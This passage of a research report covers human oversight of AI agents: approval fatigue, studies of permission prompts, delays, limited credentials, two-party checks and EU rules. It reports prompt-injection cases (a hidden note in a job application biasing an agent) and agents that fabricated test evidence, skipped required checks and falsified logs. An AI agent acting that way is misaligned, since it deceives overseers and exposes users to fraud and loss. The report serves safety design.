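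The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success when they train the next model, tired users will reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. The next model may then be better at getting approval without being any safer.

Anthropic's results support the claim about fatigue within a session. The evidence for a lasting loss of skill comes mostly from older kinds of automation, self-reports and early studies of other uses of AI, such as essay writing. Mitchell and colleagues present the training loop as a risk but don't report that anyone has measured it.

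They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan already under way, and that agents are changing faster than people can get used to them.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gives each side some support. In its experiment, 36 people each completed six programming tasks with an agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the available tests did not reveal. Participants fixed only 28 of 71 of these defects. When they missed one, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 79 percent of cases. People who often used agents did no better than those who rarely did, which counts against the idea that practice alone is enough. But the share of hidden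 defects fixed rose from 28 percent in the first three tasks to 51 percent in the last three, after participants had seen their earlier results, so feedback may help.

In two other tasks, the agent's code visibly failed. Participants caught a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came right after one of these failures, but in only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. This suggests that a visible failure may not keep people alert for long, although the second figure comes from only six people.

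Mitchell and colleagues recommend what they call strategic friction, along with changes to the supervisor's job. For example, users could record their own judgement before seeing the agent's recommendation, or answer a question about what their approval assumes. Employers could rotate supervisors, have them regularly do the work without AI, and plant known errors to test whether they are paying attention. Anthropic's study was in effect a large-scale version of this test. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that planting errors as a permanent practice would also be a form of workplace surveillance.

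Their argument also applies to auto mode. If a classifier handles nearly everything, a user who gets a prompt after the twentieth block may know little about what the agent has been doing for the past three hours.

### Fewer prompts, rules and better information

If people approve too much because they see too many prompts, fewer prompts should help. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the participants had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

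One group was asked to approve every action. A second group saw only the ten that a model had selected, which included all seven unrequested actions. A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

People asked to approve every action blocked 59.6 percent of the unrequested ones, compared with 53.9 percent for people asked about only the actions the model selected. So cutting the prompts from 18 to ten did not make people stricter. But 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone, and some users may have wanted the lounge pass once the agent suggested it.

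Participants who set rules blocked only about 40 percent of the unrequested actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions when the agent asked. Choosing "ask" only postponed the decision to a moment when the action looked useful, though it probably felt cautious. All three groups reported a similar sense of control.

The prompt's content seems to matter more. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studied actions that look harmless unless the user remembers earlier steps. For example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are permitted, but the file's contents are not. In the study, 80 people each received 12 requests, half of them unsafe,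 through one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

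Most of the improvement came from the information itself. Rearranging it around the consequence may have helped further, but the study was too small to rule out no effect. The better prompts also took about twice as long to answer as the short description, which is practical for a few decisions but not for hundreds. Because half the requests were unsafe, participants had far more reason to stay alert than a developer who sees a dangerous command once a month.

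Extra information can also falsely reassure people. Hossain and colleagues cite *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), in which a new display of an agent's actions helped people find errors faster but increased their false confidence. They also cite *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), in which people who supervised an agent on manipulative websites avoided more of the manipulation than they would have alone, but their attention narrowed and they used more mental effort.

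People are especially bad at noticing that an outsider has compromised their agent. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, gave 303 people realistic tasks with agents that the researchers had compromised. In one, a hidden note in a job application made the agent favour that candidate. Only 8.6 percent of participants noticed anything wrong. Some security warnings even increased people's trust in the agent. The warnings that worked interrupted the task and made the suspicious claim easy to check.

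### Which prompts keep attention

Browser designers faced the same problem earlier. In 2013 Akhawe and Felt analysed more than 25 million warnings in two browsers. Users clicked through fewer than a quarter of the warnings about malicious websites, but 70 percent of Chrome's warnings about security certificates. How often people ignore warnings therefore depends heavily on the design. Later experiments made people either commit to their own answer or wait before they saw an AI's suggestion. People then blindly accepted fewer wrong suggestions, but they disliked the designs that had the largest effect.

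More friction isn't always better. In an experiment by MIT and the consulting firm Accenture, participants used AI to write company summaries, and a tool highlighted parts of the text that might need attention. Stackpole reports in *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps* that two kinds of highlighting balanced accuracy and speed better than three kinds or none. Participants who benefited were no more likely to say that the highlighting had helped. The experiment concerned text rather than actions, but it suggests that asking users which prompts they find useful may be a poor way to choose them.

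The prompts most likely to hold people's attention are therefore rare, cover a whole plan, and state what will happen. Rarity should help because people got worse over a long session, though Yan's results suggest it is not enough on its own. An automated reviewer makes rare prompts practical. If an agent takes 500 harmless actions a day and the reviewer wrongly blocks 0.4 percent of them, at most two would need a person's decision.

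The main argument for plans is how much more often users reject them. But a person who approves a plan can't catch a mistake in the details of a later step, as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out. Some developers nevertheless treat the plan as a reliable guide to what the agent will do, according to research that Mitchell and colleagues cite. A plan therefore needs at least one later prompt, before any step that would be difficult or impossible to reverse.

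The manager in the payments office might approve a plan to pay the week's invoices, and the agent might later confuse Harlow Print with Harlow Printing. If the prompt were "Update supplier record?", she would probably approve it. She would be more likely to stop the mistake if it showed that Harlow Printing already has its own bank account on file, and that all future payments to it would go to an account taken from another company's invoice.

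## Which other kinds of friction can be built in, and what do they cost?

A company can limit what an agent is able to do, delay its actions, or have someone outside the workflow confirm them. Unlike approval prompts, most of these obstacles don't need a person's attention at every step. But they stop some legitimate work, and researchers have measured the effects of only a few. The best evidence is on delay and comes from gun sales and financial accounts.

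### Limits on what an agent can do

A company can give an agent **limited credentials** that cover one task and expire when it ends. If the PocketOS agent's token had opened only the test environment, the agent could not have used it to delete the live database. The limit works the same way whether the agent makes a mistake, an outsider hijacks it or a user intends harm.

Permissions tend to be too broad. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Cyber Security Centre with five agencies from allied countries, describes an imaginary company that gives its purchasing agent wide access to finance systems, email and contracts to reduce friction. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy because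 it uses its authority on behalf of someone who has none. Narrower credentials would reduce the damage, but they can't stop misuse within their scope, so an agent with permission to pay invoices can still pay a false one.

**Forbidden actions** are actions the software refuses no matter who asks. In another of the centre's examples, an agent that installs security updates can write to any file on the company's computers. A malicious insider asks it to install an update and "clean up the firewall logs", and it does both. The centre recommends keeping logs where agents can't write to them. This would also make it harder for agents to falsify the record, as some did before the Hugging Face break-in.

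A company can also forbid combinations of actions. In *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers at IBM. One described an agent that must never pass data from a confidential sales database to Google Search.

A ban fails if the agent can get the same result another way. An agent that can't use the delete command may be able to overwrite the file, or write a program that deletes it. A ban that exists only in the agent's instructions is even weaker. One IBM developer said such rules were "not really constraints", because the agent could break them.

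**Spending and rate limits** cap the damage without identifying which actions are bad. If an agent can spend at most 5,000 dollars a day, a fraudster who deceives it can take no more than that each day, but the loss can reach 150,000 dollars if nobody checks the account for a month. A limit of ten attempts a day would spread 500 fraud attempts over about seven weeks, which gives the victim time to notice. Offenders can get around the limit by using many accounts, and a limit set too low interrupts honest companies that work in bursts.

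### Time to cancel

A delay helps if someone can cancel the action and is likely to discover a reason to do so before it takes effect. Railway's 48-hour wait before deleting a volume is a good example, because people soon notice a missing database.

*Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2017) studied US laws that make buyers wait, typically two to seven days, before they receive a handgun. It compared changes in deaths between 1970 and 2014 in states that adopted a waiting period with changes in other states. It estimated that waiting periods reduced gun homicides by about 17 percent. It also found 7 to 11 percent fewer gun suicides, but this result did not hold up when the analysis allowed each state its own long-term trend.

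A second test came from a federal law that created new waiting periods in 19 states from 1994 to 1998. The estimated reduction in gun homicides was again 17 percent. Homicides by other means did not change significantly, so there was no sign that people switched weapons. But the law also required background checks, so the researchers had to separate the two effects statistically.

Other studies disagree about homicide. *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* estimated that waiting periods reduced gun homicides by only 1 percent, with a plausible range from a 13 percent fall to a 14 percent rise. The 17 percent fall lies outside that range, though the two estimates aren't strictly comparable because this one measured the effect from the fifth year after a law began. Research described in UAB's *Study shows that gun purchase delays can reduce suicide rates* found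 that delays prevent suicides but not homicides. A literature review cited in *Imperfect Synthetic Controls* also found moderate evidence of an effect on gun suicides. The effect on homicide therefore remains uncertain, while the evidence for an effect on suicide is somewhat stronger.

A waiting period for gun purchases can work because the buyer's anger or despair may pass before they get the gun. A delay before an agent acts could similarly stop someone who tells it at midnight to destroy a former employer's files and regrets it by morning. It should do less to stop a gang that makes its living from fraud.

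Financial firms use delays against fraud. By the end of 2020, 30 US states had allowed brokers and investment advisers to hold a suspicious withdrawal from an older client's account, usually for a maximum of 15 to 25 days. The firms could also call a trusted contact whom the client had named in advance, such as a relative. *Deputizing Financial Institutions to Fight Elder Abuse* (Carlin, Umar and Yi, 2022) compared states that adopted these rules at different times and found that reports of financial abuse fell. Rice Business' summary of the published study, *The Front Line Against Elder Financial Abuse*, puts the fall at 15 percent of the average level.

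Financial crimes against older people also fell in police data, which suggests a real reduction, rather than advisers filing fewer reports because a phone call had cleared up their suspicions. The study can't separate the effect of the hold from that of the call. The head of Alabama's securities division told the researchers that nine out of ten cases were handled by reaching a trusted contact, and that the hold was a last resort.

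British banks have had a similar power since 30 October 2024. According to the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK regulator, they can slow down a payment if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that someone is deceiving the customer. The extra delay can last up to 72 hours, according to the UK government's *New powers for banks to combat fraudsters*. It gives the victim, who is making the payment, time to reconsider, even though the criminal may be patient and determined.

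### Confirmation from outside the workflow

**Confirmation through a separate channel** means checking a request by a route the requester doesn't control. If an email gives new bank details for a supplier, the clerk calls the supplier on a number already on file. A forger who controls the email usually can't answer the supplier's phone. The check fails if the clerk takes the number from the email, or if the agent can edit the number on file. It also can't expose a dishonest supplier.

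**Requiring two parties for irreversible steps** prevents either from completing the step alone. For example, a bank can release money only after two people have signed, so a hijacked agent with one signature can't move the money. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes, and by a person as well when the stakes are high. Agents that use the same model and information add little protection, and two people can collude or each rely on the other to check.

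### Tested workflows instead of improvised ones

An agent that plans each task as it goes may take a route that nobody has tested. *Engineering Robustness into Personal Agents with the AI Workflow Store* (Geambasu, Raykova and colleagues, 2026) proposes a shared library of tested workflows. For each user request, the agent looks for a suitable workflow and runs it. If there is none, a team of AI agents, possibly with human experts, designs, attacks and tests a new one, then adds it to the library.

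Suppose a user asks an agent to book the Airbnb that Bob recommended by email. An improvising agent searches the inbox, where any message could contain hidden instructions from an attacker, such as to forward all the user's mail. A tested workflow might add a "Book this Recommendation" button to emails that mention accommodation on a trusted site. If an attacker fooled the software that reads the emails, the user would see a button in the wrong place, but no money would move until somebody clicked it.

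Testing takes time and computing, but many users can use the same tested workflow. The main drawback is less flexibility. In the strictest version, an agent with no matching workflow has to wait or refuse. A looser version lets it chain several workflows together, although nobody may have tested that combination. The loosest lets the agent improvise immediately while the team builds a workflow for next time, so the first user gets no extra protection. An agent could also choose the wrong workflow, or an attacker could plant a malicious one in the library.

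Geambasu and colleagues propose a plan but report no measurements. The plan depends on two untested assumptions: that AI can engineer reliable workflows at a reasonable cost, and that people's requests are similar enough for those workflows to be reused.

### A record of blocked actions

*Nidus* (Gorinevski, 2026) reports on coding agents working under fixed rules that they could not get around by persuasion. Nidus keeps a software project's requirements, design and test evidence in one place, and a program checks every change an agent proposes. For example, an agent can't mark a feature without tests as delivered. A typical check against 238 rules takes about half a second, and when the program rejects a change, the agent learns which rule it broke.

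Across 25 sessions, Gorinevski recorded 125 friction events, such as rejected changes and abandoned tasks. The project also had 78 incidents of fabricated evidence. In one case, an agent reported passing results for features it had never tested. Nidus now uses a single tool to run the tests and record the result, so agents can't write the evidence themselves. Another agent repeatedly skipped required checks before an expensive step in chip design, wasting $100 to $150 on each failed run. A new rule requires evidence of each check, in order, before the work can go ahead.

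To look for weaknesses, Gorinevski tried to remove 49 elements from a test project, one at a time. Nidus blocked 32 of the removals. Of the 17 elements that could be removed, ten were rules, which the test project had not protected as the live system does. Five more were of a type that no rule covered until Gorinevski added one. The results illustrate that fixed rules stop only the problems somebody has anticipated.

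Nidus also lets agents test a change privately, without penalty, before submitting it. This helps an honest agent find an acceptable solution, but it would also help a dishonest one search for a gap in the rules.

The record is small and comes from one organisation, whose founder built Nidus and has applied for a patent on part of it. The record also lacks a comparison with agents working without Nidus, so it is evidence that the rules blocked changes, but not that the finished software was safer.

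### Identity checks before access

A developer can ask who customers are and what they plan to do before giving them access to its most powerful models. This deters people who want to stay anonymous and makes it easier to trace those who go ahead. It is less effective against anyone who uses a stolen API key, buys access from a reseller or switches to an open-weight model. Customers who give their real identity may also still have bad intentions.

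*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that restricting access will become less practical as capable models become cheaper to build and more developers can build them. It recommends also putting obstacles later in the chain of events that leads to harm, where they work whichever model the offender uses. For example, a company can make its employees' contact details harder for fraudsters to find and require a colleague's approval before anyone opens its most sensitive files.

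### What developers build in

Lee and colleagues asked each developer to pick one risk that their team had tried to reduce and to list the controls they used.

| Control | Developers who described it (of 35) |
|---|---|
| Fixed actions, responses or output formats | 15 |
| Automatic checks of the agent's work | 14 |
| Filtering of data going in and out | 11 |
| Access control | 9 |
| Limits on tools and on what they can affect | 8 |
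| Human approval | 7 |
| Time limits | 3 |

Each developer discussed only one risk, so the low numbers at the bottom don't mean that most teams lack these controls. The developers also all worked for one company. Still, they described fixed actions twice as often as human approval. One described turning an agent into a "predefined workflow", which resembles the Workflow Store on a small scale.

Twenty-two developers mentioned the engineering work that controls require, which continues after release as new attacks appear. Twelve said that controls reduced the agent's performance. As one put it, "the more you limit these tools, the less valued" the agent is. Fifteen described risks that they saw as partly another team's responsibility, which suggests that teams may not build a check even when it is worth building.

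### When is a check worth its cost?

The average net value of a check, for each action it covers, is

p·d·L − c − (1 − p)·f·b

- *p* is the chance that the action would cause harm.
- *d* is the share of harmful actions that the check catches.
- *L* is the loss from a harmful action.
- *c* is the cost of checking one action.
- *f* is the share of harmless actions that the check wrongly blocks.
- *b* is the cost of each wrongful block.

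Suppose that one action in 10,000 is harmful and would cost 50,000 dollars. A perfect check would save an average of 5 dollars per action. If a reviewer earns 60 dollars an hour and spends 30 seconds on each approval prompt, the review costs 50 cents per action. Testers early in Anthropic's experiment caught 17 percent of harmful actions. At that rate, the review prevents an average of 85 cents of loss per action and is worth doing. After 50 or more prompts, the testers caught only 5 percent, a rate that would prevent 25 cents of loss, less than the review costs.

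Both results leave out the cost of false blocks. If the more attentive reviewer also stops one harmless action in 100, and each false block wastes $40 of work, false blocks cost 40 cents per action and turn a gain of 35 cents into a loss of 5 cents.

False blocks matter even more for strict automated checks. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested software that makes an agent pause when information, verification or permission is missing. In a preliminary test of 144 scenarios, it blocked 87.5 to 91 percent of hazardous actions, with usability of 75 to 92 percent on authorised tasks. Suppose a similar check catches 90 percent of harmful actions, wrongly blocks 8 percent of harmless ones and costs 50 cents. With the same risk and loss as before, it pays for itself only if a false block costs less than about 50 dollars. If it wrongly blocks 25 percent of harmless actions, the limit falls to 16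 dollars. Everyday work probably contains fewer difficult cases than the test did, so a real system might cause fewer false blocks.

When a company already has another check, *d* should count only what that check misses. In Anthropic's experiment, people caught six dangerous commands that the classifier had allowed, out of 1,053. At the same risk and loss, adding a person to review every command would prevent about 3 cents of loss per action and cost 50 cents in labor.

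The formula is harder to apply to misuse because the check can change *p*. A visible check may deter fraud before anyone attempts it, so its catch rate alone would understate its value. But if half of the blocked fraud moves to another company, the 85 cents of prevented loss shrinks to 42.5 cents for society as a whole, which is less than the check costs.

Companies also rarely know *p*. With a 17 percent catch rate and no false blocks, the check breaks even when about one action in 17,000 is harmful. A company would have to observe many thousands of actions to tell whether its agent's rate of harmful actions is above or below that.

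### The payments office, redesigned

Friction is best placed where harm is both likely and serious. In the payments office, a change to a bank account meets both conditions, while most other steps can run without added friction.

| Step | Friction |
|---|---|
| Read an invoice, match it to an order, draft a payment | None |
| Pay up to $1,000 to a known supplier at its usual account | Payments leave in the evening, so staff can cancel them until then. The agent can send at most $10,000 a day this way |
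| Make any larger payment | The manager approves it with the invoice and order in front of her |
| Add a supplier or change its bank account | The agent can only submit a request. The records clerk calls a number from an independent source, and the new details take effect after three working days |
| Delete a payment record | The agent can never do this |

For an existing supplier, the clerk uses the phone number already on file, which the agent can't edit. If the agent again confuses Harlow Print with Harlow Printing and asks to change Harlow Printing's bank details, the clerk calls Harlow Printing and learns that it has not changed banks. The same call would expose a forged letter. If the clerk is dishonest, the three-day wait gives others a chance to object, provided the system also notifies the supplier at its old address.

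Suppose the office makes 10,000 payments a month and receives 50 requests to change bank details. At ten minutes each, the calls take about eight hours. A 30-second prompt before every payment would take 83 hours.

The formula gives a similar answer. Suppose one request in 100 is false, and each false request would cost 20,000 dollars. A call costs 10 dollars and catches 80 percent of the false requests, so each call prevents 160 dollars of loss on average. If the clerk called before every payment, and only one payment in 10,000 was false, each call would prevent an average loss of 1.60 dollars, which is less than the 10 dollars it costs.

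These figures are hypothetical. Under this design, fraudsters can still keep their invoices below the limit, so someone has to check a sample of small payments. The office also needs a reliable source for a new supplier's telephone number.

### Who bears the cost

Friction mostly burdens honest users because they make most of the requests. A supplier that really has changed banks may receive its money three days late. According to The Independent, British banks that delay a payment have to tell the customer how to unblock it and compensate them for any interest or late fees. This gives banks a reason to avoid unnecessary holds. A company that slows down its agent usually has no such obligation to the people it keeps waiting.

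A delay can be dangerous for someone with an urgent need. In the Philadelphia trial, a block that prevented risky prescriptions also delayed treatment for four patients. A waiting period for handguns also delays a buyer who wants protection from a violent former partner. An emergency exception can help, but offenders will claim emergencies too. The exception is safer if someone reviews each use afterwards.

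Friction can also slow defenders more than attackers. A security team may need a powerful model to find the same weaknesses a criminal is looking for. If the team waits a week for an identity check while the criminal uses a stolen key, the criminal may find the weaknesses first. A two-person rule can cause similar trouble at night, when an agent needs to disconnect an infected computer and the second person is asleep. A company could let the agent disconnect the computer at once, since staff can reconnect it later, and require a second person only before the agent erases anything.

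Bernardi and colleagues describe a similar trade-off in restricting what a model knows. Removing its knowledge of virology might hinder a terrorist, but it would also hinder students and scientists who work on disease.

The people who decide how much friction to add often don't bear the harm it would prevent. A developer sees the engineering cost and the slower product, while a customer or a stranger may suffer the accident. Tests of agents can reinforce this bias against friction. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite research showing that some tests of web agents give a score of zero both to an agent that stops and to one that leaks a user's credit card details.

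### What official guidance and the law require

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's guidance is among the most detailed government advice on agents. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, released it on 1 May with the other agencies that wrote it. The guidance does not bind companies.

The agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive information, and never giving them broad or unrestricted access. A company that followed this advice strictly might not let an agent pay suppliers at all. They also say that people, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. Approval should always be required for high-impact actions and for steps where a mistake would do serious harm, such as deleting critical records. Agents should not be able to change their own permissions.

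The guidance covers nearly every form of friction in this section, including temporary credentials and rate limits. It doesn't estimate how much harm each one prevents, and it says methods for testing agents' security are still developing. Until those methods mature, it advises companies to put reversibility and containing risk ahead of efficiency.

The European Union's AI Act will require the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Under Article 14, those people must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output and stop it. They must also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people generally have to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

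Article 14 applies only to high-risk AI systems, which would normally include an agent that screens job applicants but probably not one that only pays supplier invoices. It also sets no minimum catch rate, so regulators and courts will have to decide whether a tired employee clicking through prompts counts as effective oversight.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.
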